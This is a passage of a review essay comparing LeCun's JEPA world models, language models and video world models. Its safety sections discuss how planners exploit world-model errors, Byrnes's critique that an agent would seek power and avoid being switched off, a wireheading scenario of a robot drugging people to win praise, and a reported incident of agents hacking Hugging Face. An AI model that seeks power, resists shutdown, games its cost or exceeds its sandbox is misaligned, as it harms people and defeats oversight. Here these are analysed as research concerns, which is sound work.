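*H-JEPA* (2026) also has three levels, which it trains together. The higher levels drop fast-changing details that they cannot predict over their longer time spans. The hierarchy planned better than a single level and needed less computation, but it had not yet controlled a physical robot or been given goals in words. HWM, the earlier design with several time scales, has controlled a real arm. It raised success at picking up and placing objects from 0% to 70%, according to *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and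 Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026). Better prediction will not be enough to make long plans succeed. The same paper cites studies in which they failed even with a perfect world model, because the search ran out of computation or the planner was minimizing the wrong quantity.

Memory is further behind. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) asked for persistent memory, specifically "large-scale associative memories", and AMI Labs promised persistent memory in the press release quoted in *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*. The memory in *Stuck in Place* (2026) corrects a JEPA's predictions near situations the agent has already been in, but the program rebuilds it in every episode. A robot with this memory that learned a drawer sticks would have to learn it again in the next episode. Agents based on language models can at least keep notes in ordinary files, a crude form of memory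 that survives a restart.

Learning during use has a working prototype, *AdaJEPA* (2026). Most world models stay frozen while they plan, but *AdaJEPA* adapts its model to the current situation by updating it after each action, using the difference between what it predicted and what happened. A general agent would have to accumulate such updates for months without losing older skills, and it would also have to estimate its own uncertainty. LeCun told Manyika that future systems should predict how reliable their predictions are and try actions whose results are uncertain, as babies do when they drop toys from a high chair.

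### The safety claim at its strongest

LeCun calls his approach objective-driven AI. People state the objective and the guardrails explicitly, and the planner applies them to every predicted outcome before the agent acts. Developers could test a guardrail separately and give the agent a new task without retraining its world model. A language model, by contrast, learns safe behaviour from examples and ratings, and an unusual request may get round that training. LeCun told *TIME* that an objective-driven system "by construction" cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He said of such systems to *Newsweek* that "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals" (quoted in VentureBeat, 2026).

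In an August 2025 LinkedIn post, LeCun named empathy and submission to humans as the two main guardrails, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. He also wanted many simple rules. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives the example that a robot should not swing its arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

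The 2022 formula does not provide this guarantee, because it adds the guardrails to the other costs, and a large enough reduction in those costs can outweigh them. Suppose a robot with a knife can take a 4-metre route close to a person or a 10-metre detour. If each metre adds 1 to the total cost and passing close adds 5, the totals are 9 and 10, so the robot passes close. To provide the guarantee, the planner would have to reject every plan that it predicts will break a guardrail, however low the plan's other costs. The configurator must also be unable to turn the guardrails down. LeCun himself warned that complex adjustment of the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives hard to control.

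The fast policies leave another gap because they produce an action directly from the representation, without using the world model or the cost module, so nothing checks that action against the guardrails. A developer could add a check, but it would use up some of the time that the policy saves.

### Who writes the cost, and what it can read

Developers can easily write "stay a metre away from people", but the cost module receives a representation, and no developer chose what its numbers mean. Someone has to train another network to estimate the distance to the nearest person from these numbers. The guardrail is therefore a trained network with frozen parameters, and like any other image classifier, it can be wrong about people in unfamiliar clothes or positions. Guardrails for submission and empathy are much harder to build, because there is no agreed way to measure either, and two people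 may give opposite orders.

Even a perfect guardrail applies only to what the model predicts. Suppose a robot has to carry a kettle of boiling water to a table and must stay a metre away from people. Its planner picks the route with the lowest score among those the guardrail allows. A detour scores 10, and a shortcut past a child half hidden behind a chair scores 4. The model was trained on few examples of half-hidden children and predicts an empty floor, so the shortcut passes the guardrail and the planner chooses it.

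Search makes such mistakes far more likely to matter. If the model is badly overoptimistic about one plan in 1,000, a planner that evaluates 10 random plans has about a 1% chance of including such a plan. With 8,000 plans, the number V-JEPA 2-AC tried for each movement, the chance is over 99.9%. The planner will then tend to pick that plan, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited the flaws in its simulated Doom.

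*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested two common search methods on published world models and found plans that exploit the models' errors in ways the models could not detect. Restricting the actions to a permitted range removed only some of these plans. Hierarchies have the same weakness. *CriticJEPA* (2026) cites a two-level model in which the search exploited the upper level's predictor.

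*CriticJEPA* uses the world model to evaluate plans proposed by another network instead of searching for its own. The model could tell good proposals from bad ones even where its ranking of its own search results was uninformative. This probably makes an agent safer, but it also limits the agent to plans the other network can propose, and LeCun wants agents to search so that they can solve problems they have not trained for. *Recursive Self-Models* uses the results of plans it has carried out to correct its upper level. That is a sensible way to learn from harmless mistakes such as dropping a block, but not from mistakes that injure people, such as spilling boiling water on them.

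### Byrnes's critique

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) made two main objections to the intrinsic cost. One concerns the drives LeCun suggested, including hunger, pain and curiosity. If an agent has to keep its battery charged and predicts that people may not recharge it, it has a reason to take control of its power supply. Removing the battery drive would not be enough, because an agent designing a better solar cell would also be more likely to succeed if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off.

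LeCun usually answers a different worry, that AI will have a drive to dominate. He told Perrigo, in *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, that evolution gave people this drive because they are a social species, that orangutans lack it, and that AI will be "subservient to us" because people set its goals. Byrnes's agent seeks power without any such drive, because power helps with almost any goal, including one that people gave it.

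Byrnes also objects that nobody knows how to write a cost for kindness. LeCun's paper mentions only a few ideas, such as a low cost when the agent perceives joy in people nearby. Byrnes tried to turn them into a procedure. People score video frames on whether anyone in them is happy, in pain or praising the robot, a network learns to predict the scores, and developers freeze it inside the cost module. A robot could then strap people to beds and give them morphine and heroin until they thanked it, and the network might give this the best possible score. LeCun's simple rules about knives and collisions would not prevent this, and the network itself was supposed to measure empathy.

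Two trained parts can fail here, the frozen network on scenes unlike its labelled examples and the critic on plans unlike anything the agent has done. The same failures are possible in the kettle example, but an agent that could invent new technology would have a far wider range of plans in which to find errors.

One reader objected that the cost module would receive representations, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might help the frozen network but would make labelling harder, because a representation also reflects how the system interprets a scene. Another problem raised in the discussion was that a fixed cost module conflicts with a world model that keeps learning. Further training could rotate a representation without making its predictions worse, so that a number that once gave the distance to a person now gives the height of a table. The frozen guardrail would still use it as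 a distance. One suggestion was to let the world model change slowly enough for people to keep up, perhaps very little in five years, but that would give up most of the benefit of learning during use.

Byrnes invited LeCun to respond, but LeCun's public answers to such concerns have been general. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a reply from outside LeCun's group, proposes changes to the architecture, so it defends a different design from the one Byrnes criticized.

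Byrnes thinks a safe version probably exists, since people are sometimes kind. He also grants that it helps to know which part of the system is the world model and which is the critic, even if the numbers inside each are unreadable. LeCun's design may therefore be easier to inspect and correct than a language model, but its structure alone does not make it safe. LeCun came close to saying this himself when he told *TIME* that making AI safe was a complicated engineering problem that nobody had begun to solve, for lack of a good design.

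### His remarks on rogue agents

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them.

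If he is right, the incident is evidence against part of his safety claim. Agents that do exactly what people ask can still break into another company's systems, so restricting an agent to the objectives it is given does not make it safe. The guardrails would have to provide all the protection and be much better than the sandboxes.

On 12 October LeCun told a meeting in Seoul that developers can also fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, the Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reports. This narrows the contrast he drew in the Paris talk transcribed by Language Log, where he wanted systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In Seoul he also said that, with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He had compared AI to aviation in the *TIME* interview too, and the magazine's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died in the trial and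 error that made flying safe.

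## The case that language models will keep the lead

Language models have no separate world model for a planner to use, no cost module and no configurator, and their defenders think they don't need these parts. In their view, training on text already produces a usable model of the world, which improves with scale and reinforcement learning, and developers can add images, video and robot movements as further data.

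Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Predicting the next token well, he said, requires understanding the reality that produced it. In a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive that year, he gave the example of a detective novel that breaks off just before the detective names the murderer. A network that fills in the right name may have worked out who did it or guessed from the conventions of detective novels. Researchers turned to worlds simple enough for them to check which of the two a network was doing.

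### World models in networks trained on moves

In the classic experiment, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022, *Emergent World Representations*) trained a small language model only on the moves of 20 million random games of Othello. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, against 93% before training. Memorization could not explain this, because when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on all games rose only to 0.02%.

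They then trained a probe to read each square's state (black, white or empty) from the network's internal activity. Its lowest error rate was 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. They also altered the activity until the probe read one disc as the other colour. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it seems to have been using the board it had inferred. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated this with seven language models and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

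But a network can make legal moves without having learned much about the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, where players can drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

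They found a similar problem in networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were possible, and the networks usually found the shortest route. But the street map that best fitted their routes had flyovers that do not exist and streets running in impossible directions. When the researchers forced detours, the networks' route planning broke down.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The formulas were nonsense and differed for each sample of solar systems, which shows that the network had learned to continue orbits without learning the law of gravity.

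Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced this failure to the experiment's design. The original design divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. The network then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it learned Newtonian forces.

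This favors the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, because it can evidently learn the physics. But the remedies also support LeCun's complaint about tokens, because one was to stop cutting a continuous quantity into symbols and the other was to use far fewer symbols, which makes predictions coarser. The last step also depended on people knowing that the next position follows from the latest ones.

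Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, played chess against 24 networks to try to force illegal moves, and every network made some. One network, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 67% of games against random play and in 97% against their best attack. In most of the networks, the board state that a probe could read from the network had no causal role in choosing the next move, unlike in the original Othello experiment.

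Probes on ordinary language models need similar caution. A 2024 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark read the locations of cities and the dates of historical figures from Llama-2, and called such representations "the basic ingredients of a world model". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with fixed word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur together. These explained 50–59% of the variation in location, compared with about 90% for Llama-2. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries closed most of the gap. Llama-2 was better mainly at putting places in the right country and people in the right century, and every method ordered items within those groups poorly.

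All these networks are small by 2026 standards, and those trained on games, routes or orbits each received only one kind of data. The experiments show that next-token prediction can produce a world model and that good predictions do not guarantee one. They can't show how coherent the world models in the leading systems are.

### A proof that capable agents contain world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals "must have learned a predictive model of its environment".

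Their environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent sees the whole state. A goal consists of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of reaching each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ an estimate calculated only from the agent's choices. Then

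|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that a sticking door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent can press a green button, which wins if the door opens at most k times in the next 100 pushes, or a red button, which wins if it opens more than k times. A competent agent presses red if k is 50 and green if k is 90. It should switch when k is near 70, so an observer can estimate the probability from the agent's choices without looking inside it.

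For this door, the largest possible error in the estimate is:

| Agent's success, relative to the best possible | n = 11 | n = 101 | n = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

An agent that pursues very long goals must therefore contain an accurate model, even if it usually fails. Richens and colleagues tested agents that broke the theorem's conditions by failing some goals completely. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the models' average error still shrank at roughly the predicted rate as goals got longer.

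Two later papers relax the assumption that the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also covers agents that choose at random, as language models usually do when they sample tokens, if δ is below one half. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) assumes that the environment can be restarted, which is realistic for software but not for a physical setting such as a kitchen.

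The theorem undermines the argument that language models lack a world model because they have no separate component for one. Any system that can reach enough long-range goals must contain a world model, with or without such a component. But the theorem does not show that any existing language model can reach enough of these goals, and it applies to only one environment at a time. A model that can reach almost any goal in a file system must have learned what commands do to files, but it need not have learned how a cup tips over.

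The theorem also doesn't require the agent to know about rare events. If an action causes a spill once in 1,000 attempts, an agent with n = 101 and 90% relative success can have an error of almost 0.005, nearly five times the true probability, so its choices could be consistent with a spill being impossible. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model, so the theorem is more relevant to agents that work for hours than to a chatbot answering a single question.

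The proof also establishes only that the information exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it for planning. Richens and colleagues say that their result motivates explicitly model-based designs, and they cite LeCun's 2022 paper as an example. If every general agent has to learn a world model anyway, training one directly may be more efficient. LeCun and his opponents can both accept the theorem, because it leaves open which kind of training learns the model best.

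### What language models achieved in 2026

The strongest evidence that a leading language model can build a world model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's scores from September. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the perfect score that its successor achieved with a special set-up, and two November reviews by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, give the remaining figures:

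| Date | Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models at launch | under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the difference to this software. The adapter does explain the gap between the two scores, but according to ARC Prize's description it supplies memory, not the rules of the games. With the adapter, Astra scored above 98% at both medium and maximum reasoning effort. Without it, more effort raised the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. Astra seems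 to have had more trouble keeping track of its own work than understanding the games.

Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, it turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models". It wrote down the rules as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the game state and planning its moves. These are world models in LeCun's sense, since they predict what an action will do, but they consist of text and Astra built them while playing.

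Gary Marcus, who had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called the result "extraordinarily vindicating". Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, still rejects OpenAI president Greg Brockman's claims that the model is artificial general intelligence. He writes that it is still unknown how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

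Progress in mathematics was even more dramatic. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, along with two AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture related to P versus NP in algebraic complexity and open since the late 1970s. The LessWrong analysis *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

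Results on long tasks fit the claim that language models keep improving with further training. The independent evaluator METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. That length rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models by November 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If that pace held for another year, the length would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. But METR's tasks are mostly software work, so the trend cannot be extended to housework.

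The Remote Labor Index is a better test of whether progress extends beyond work that a computer can check. It gives agents real freelance projects, and people judge whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra. The model still fails on most projects, but a sixteenfold rise in the success rate in about a year is hard to reconcile with the view that the method has reached its limit.

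### Language models with bodies

LeCun expects language models to fail in the physical world. The main challenge to that prediction is the vision-language-action model. Developers take a network already trained on text and images and train it further on recordings of robots to turn a camera image and an instruction into movements. Its earlier training helps it recognize a mug and understand "put it away". Teaching it these things from scratch would take an enormous number of robot demonstrations.

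Early versions wrote movements as tokens. If each action is seven numbers and the robot plans 10 actions at a time, the network has to run 70 times in sequence, once for each number's token. Lee cites one to three decisions a second for the 55-billion-parameter version of Google's RT-2 and about five for a smaller one, which is too slow to catch a slipping glass. Newer designs such as π0 keep the pretrained network but generate a series of continuous movements together, and such methods can control a robot 30 to 100 times a second.

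In April 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that π0.5, its successor to π0, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it did not always succeed. This task is close to LeCun's example of clearing a table in an unfamiliar house. Vision-language-action models have therefore solved part of the problem he cites against language models, but they are nowhere near reliable enough to replace a person.

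Whether these robots count as a success for language models is debatable. The robots learn about objects and instructions largely from text and images, but they learn to move from demonstrations, and the part that moves the arm no longer predicts tokens. Some designs also borrow from LeCun. VLA-JEPA trains a language-based robot model to predict future representations as well, and JEPA-VLA gives such a model the representations produced by a video JEPA. If these combinations work best, JEPAs could become a useful component of language-based robots without replacing language models.

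Tests of physical and spatial reasoning show clear weaknesses:

- *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models based on text, describes a test called ENACT in which leading models did barely better than chance at predicting the results of several physical steps in a row. People were highly accurate.
- *ScratchWorld* (2026) had models track a simulated world. After 20 steps they still had 88–94% of the whole state right, but only 76–88% of the parts hidden from view, and they got every detail right in only 38–62% of cases.
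- Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Agent*, made eight models responsible for keeping a simulated world running. Scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure, and every model was worst at checking what had caused what.

The first two results predate GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may do better. But the pattern fits what LeCun would predict. Astra's notes work well when a game has a few exact rules and changes only when the player moves. In a kitchen, water keeps heating while nobody is looking, and a written note is a poor way to record how fast it heats. However, the best JEPA only matched a leading language model on the physics test IntPhys-X.

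### LeCun's reply and his record

LeCun still responds to these successes by arguing that manipulating symbols is the easy case for a computer, and that no robot can match a cat or a ten-year-old. Other roboticists agree that physical tasks are harder. Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that picking up a mug involves geometry, motion and contact, which he called "much more complex than just predicting the next word", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

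This fairly describes what machines still can't do, but it doesn't explain why. Text is plentiful and recordings of robot movements are scarce, so language-based robots may be behind because they lack data, not because they learn in the wrong way. LeCun's best answer is that a JEPA can learn from ordinary video, which is also plentiful. His case would be much stronger if JEPA robots were ahead on household tasks, but so far they are not.

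His specific predictions have had mixed results:

| Claim | Record by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| No text would teach even a "GPT-5000" that an object moves with the table it rests on (2022) | Contradicted within about a year |
| Accumulating errors doom models that write token by token (2023) | Contradicted where errors can be checked and repaired; open for long tasks without a check |
| Just scaling up language models will not lead to human-level AI (2025) | Still standing, but hard to test, because developers have added reinforcement learning, search and other data |
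| Language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the results of their actions (2026) | Contradicted in abstract games; partly right about physical events and hidden changes |
| Language models are "completely useless" for video and sensor data (2026) | Contradicted by robots built on them |
| AI cannot learn physical tasks as quickly as a child or a teenager | Still standing |

In each of the contradicted claims, LeCun either treated a weakness of the models of the time as a permanent limit of the method or described a real weakness as a total inability. His claims about learning physical skills have held up much better. They concern what a machine can physically do, so a correct verbal answer from a language model cannot refute them, as it could his remark about the table.

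## The case for world models that generate video and 3D scenes

Many researchers agree with LeCun that AI needs a separate world model, but they want it to generate what a camera would see. Video models lead even in robotics, the field that should suit his approach best. *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, by the Princeton roboticist animajumdar (2026), says that in early 2026 "world model" in that field meant a video model.

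### How a video generator responds to an action

A typical video world model has an encoder E, a predictor and a decoder D. If xₜ is the current frame and aₜ the action, it produces the next frame in three steps:

zₜ = E(xₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ ~ p(zₜ₊₁ | z₁, …, zₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

x̂ₜ₊₁ = D(ẑₜ₊₁)

Developers first train the encoder and decoder together to compress frames and rebuild them, then freeze both. Next they train the predictor on recordings that include the actions, teaching it to denoise a frame using the earlier frames and the action. When someone uses the finished model, the predictor starts from pure noise and removes it in several rounds. The decoder turns the result into an image, the program adds the new frame to the history, and the user presses the next key.

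*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) notes that nearly all of these "pixel" models predict representations, as a JEPA does, rather than predicting pixels directly. They differ from a JEPA in their encoder, which learned to keep whatever the decoder needs to redraw the frame.

Most internet video has no record of actions, but the first Genie model, from Google DeepMind, learned to infer them. One part of the network compared successive frames and chose a code from a short list to describe the change. These codes then worked as the controls of simple 2D games.

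The design has two built-in weaknesses. Each generated frame becomes input for the next, so small mistakes accumulate and the scene drifts. Generation also takes a lot of computation. At 20 frames a second and 10 rounds of noise removal per frame, the predictor runs 200 times for every second of video, and the history it has to process keeps growing. PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google's Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025) quotes a Google statement explaining that if a user returns to a place after a minute, the model has to retrieve what was there, several times a second.

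### Genie and the Dreamer agents

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a text prompt into a world that a user can walk around in. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, it draws on up to a minute of earlier frames and keeps a scene consistent for several minutes at 720p. Google's *Ask a Techspert* stresses that the model itself generates details such as spilled water and a rolling ball, with no game engine running in the background. In January 2026, Google opened Genie 3 to paying subscribers in the United States (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*).

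Genie 4 followed in October 2026 and was the first in the line to generate sound, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). Users can change the weather or add characters while the simulation runs. But Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists serious limits. The model supports only about a minute of continuous interaction, which is enough for a robot to pick up a cup but far too short for it to clear a table. Objects may change or vanish, especially in long runs or after several complicated edits. The model also has trouble when several independent characters interact.

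Google DeepMind has always presented the Genie models as places to train other AI systems, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*. The Dreamer agents, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, are the best evidence that such training works. A Dreamer agent learns a world model from recorded experience, then practises inside it by reinforcement learning. The first three versions learned compact representations partly by reconstructing images, but they practised in these representations without generating frames. Wang and colleagues report in their survey that DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and an earlier version learned on a real robot.

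Dreamer 4, an agent from September 2025, practised inside a video model of Minecraft. It learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded play and became the first agent to obtain diamonds without practising in the real game. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts. The result still shows that an agent can learn behaviour lasting much longer than the video its model can reliably generate, because it can practise the task in short pieces.

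### Cosmos and the missing measurements

Nvidia's Cosmos, now in its third version, is meant for developers of robots and self-driving cars. It combines pretrained video models with tools for selecting training video and adapting the models to a particular machine. One version generates rare driving situations as training data. Another, Cosmos Policy, produces a robot's actions as well as predicted video. With traditional simulation software, people have to model every new scene, whereas a developer can adapt Cosmos by giving it more recordings.

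Generated video can look real without obeying physics. In a test of GameNGen, a video model of the game Doom, people picked out the real game only 58–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But Wang and colleagues point out that such models learn which images tend to follow which, and nothing guarantees that energy is conserved or that solid objects stay solid. The same action may also have different results on different runs.

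Suppose a carmaker wants to know how far from a pedestrian a simulated car stopped. A traditional simulator can report the distance exactly, but with a video model, another network has to estimate it from the picture. Only 6 of the 163 models in the survey let a user query the state of objects or physical quantities while the simulation runs. LeCun's opponents often criticize JEPAs for having unreadable representations, but a person or network still has to interpret a video correctly.

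### Marble and Atlas

A 3D scene generator avoids one kind of drift by storing the scene. Marble, from World Labs, turns text or pictures into a 3D scene. Such scenes are often stored as a very large number of small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs called splats, which ordinary graphics software can draw from any position. If a user turns away from a door and back, the door is still there because its splats are still in the file. A video model has to retain information about the door and draw it again.

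In September 2026 World Labs introduced Atlas, a more general model (World Labs, *Atlas*, 2026). It works with text, images, video and 3D data, and can reconstruct a real place from one to several dozen photographs. It can also generate up to a minute of video at 1440p along an exact camera path. World Labs reports that Atlas improves as training computation increases and expects this to continue. The company released it to users in November and plans to build future versions of Marble on it.

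A stored scene does not predict what happens when somebody pushes the furniture. Splats record how a cup looks from every side, but not its weight or even that it is separate from the table. World Labs offers a tool that converts splats into meshes, the surfaces that game engines use. An engine can then simulate the push using equations that people wrote. This is useful for building practice environments for robots, but the predictions come from the engine and not from the scene generator.

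### Whether reconstruction wastes capacity or prevents mistakes

The sharpest attack on LeCun's design from this side comes from a group led by Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, argue that a model should not have to work in pixels but that it "should learn from" them. Let h be the encoder, f the predictor and g a decoder. If o is the current observation, a the action and o′ the next observation, the two possible errors are

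L_latent = ‖f(h(o), a) − h(o′)‖

L_gen = ‖g(f(h(o), a)) − o′‖

A JEPA minimizes the first, which falls to zero if the encoder collapses. The second compares the prediction with the actual observation, so a collapsed encoder cannot reduce it to zero unless every observation is the same. Xing and colleagues also offer a theorem. If encoding a decoded representation changes it by at most ε, then

L_latent ≤ L_gen + ε

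A model that predicts observations well must also predict representations well, but the reverse is not necessarily true. A JEPA could therefore make important mistakes that do not show up in its training error.

The theorem's inequality is guaranteed only if the encoder does not stretch distances. If an encoder multiplies every position by 10 and the decoder divides by 10, they undo each other perfectly, so ε is 0, but L_latent is ten times L_gen. The general point still holds, because a loss computed on an encoder's output can leave out errors in the information the encoder discards.

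But LeCun wants the encoder to discard information. If a model mispredicts the leaves beside a road, L_gen is large and L_latent can be small, and he would call that a success. The inequality can't be used to distinguish harmless omissions from dangerous ones. Reconstruction doesn't reliably keep what matters either. In an image of 256 by 256 pixels, a ball 10 pixels across takes up about 0.1% of the area. Leaving it out barely increases a decoder's average error, even if the only task is to catch the ball.

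Xing and colleagues' claim that a JEPA is hard to diagnose is better supported. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) confirms that a JEPA's prediction error is a poor guide to how well it plans. Each model's representations also have their own scale, so developers cannot compare prediction errors directly between models. Both planning and prediction were much worse in situations rare in the training data.

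They also defend tokens, which LeCun wants to replace with continuous numbers. They prove that a long enough sequence of tokens can distinguish any two inputs, however similar. Longer sequences are more efficient than larger vocabularies. Two tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 can identify a million states, while a single token would need a vocabulary of a million. Tokens can therefore carry the information, but a network may not learn well from them. The network trained on planetary orbits, for example, failed partly because of its tokens.

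### Experiments on pixels and representations

Wang and colleagues cite a probing study as evidence that prediction, and not reconstruction, makes a video model's representations useful for action. The study itself supports a weaker conclusion. Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, tested how well a small network could infer a simulated robot arm's movement from the representations of its camera images. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average movement. They tested each encoder as released and again after training it to infer actions:

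| Encoder | What it originally learned to do | As released | After action training |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Predict representations of hidden video | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| VideoMAE | Predict pixels of hidden video | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Web-DINO | Represent still images | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Cosmos-1 image tokenizer | Compress and rebuild still images | −0.36 | −0.29 |

V-JEPA 2 scored highest after the extra training, but VideoMAE, which learned by predicting pixels, was slightly ahead before it. In a more carefully matched comparison, the final scores were 0.86 and 0.83. The large gap in the table is between encoders that learned from video and those that learned from still images. Learning to rebuild single images evidently prepares an encoder poorly for understanding movement, but these results are little evidence against predicting pixels over time. Encoders with better scores also did not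 clearly make robots more successful in unfamiliar conditions.

Scardecchia and Yang separated the two training aims more cleanly. They began with an artificial world described by 102 numbers, two that followed from the agent's actions and 100 that were random. All the numbers varied by about the same amount, so training an encoder only to reconstruct them did not favor the two useful ones. The encoder recovered those two reliably only when its representation was almost as large as the input. An encoder trained only for predictability kept the two and lost nearly everything else. Training for both aims preserved almost as much detail as reconstruction alone and made the error in predicting the next representation almost 50 times smaller.

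They then used real videos of robot arms. They trained several encoders until each could rebuild frames equally well, and trained the same kind of video world model on each. The table gives the error in the generated frames, multiplied by 1,000:

| Aim added to reconstruction | Unfamiliar robot set-ups | Only two rounds of noise removal | End of the longest videos | Encoder training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
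| None | 33.9 | 16.0 | 33.3 | 4,400 |
| Predict the next frame's pixels | 34.2 | 14.5 | 32.6 | 8,900 |
| Predict the next representation | 29.1 | 12.4 | 30.0 | 156,500 |

Predicting representations helped most on hard tasks, while predicting future pixels helped little. This supports LeCun's view that a model should predict representations, even when the goal is to make video. But these encoders also learned to reconstruct, and when the objective of predicting representations was added, they needed about 35 times as many steps to reach the same picture quality.

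A change to the decoder removed most of this conflict. Scardecchia and Yang let the decoder see an earlier frame, so it could copy the table and background, and the representation had to encode only what had changed. With equal training for all encoders, the new decoder and representation prediction together cut the error on unfamiliar robots by 24%. The decoder alone accounted for just over half of that improvement. The combined model also matched the quality of the ordinary model with only a fifth as many denoising steps.

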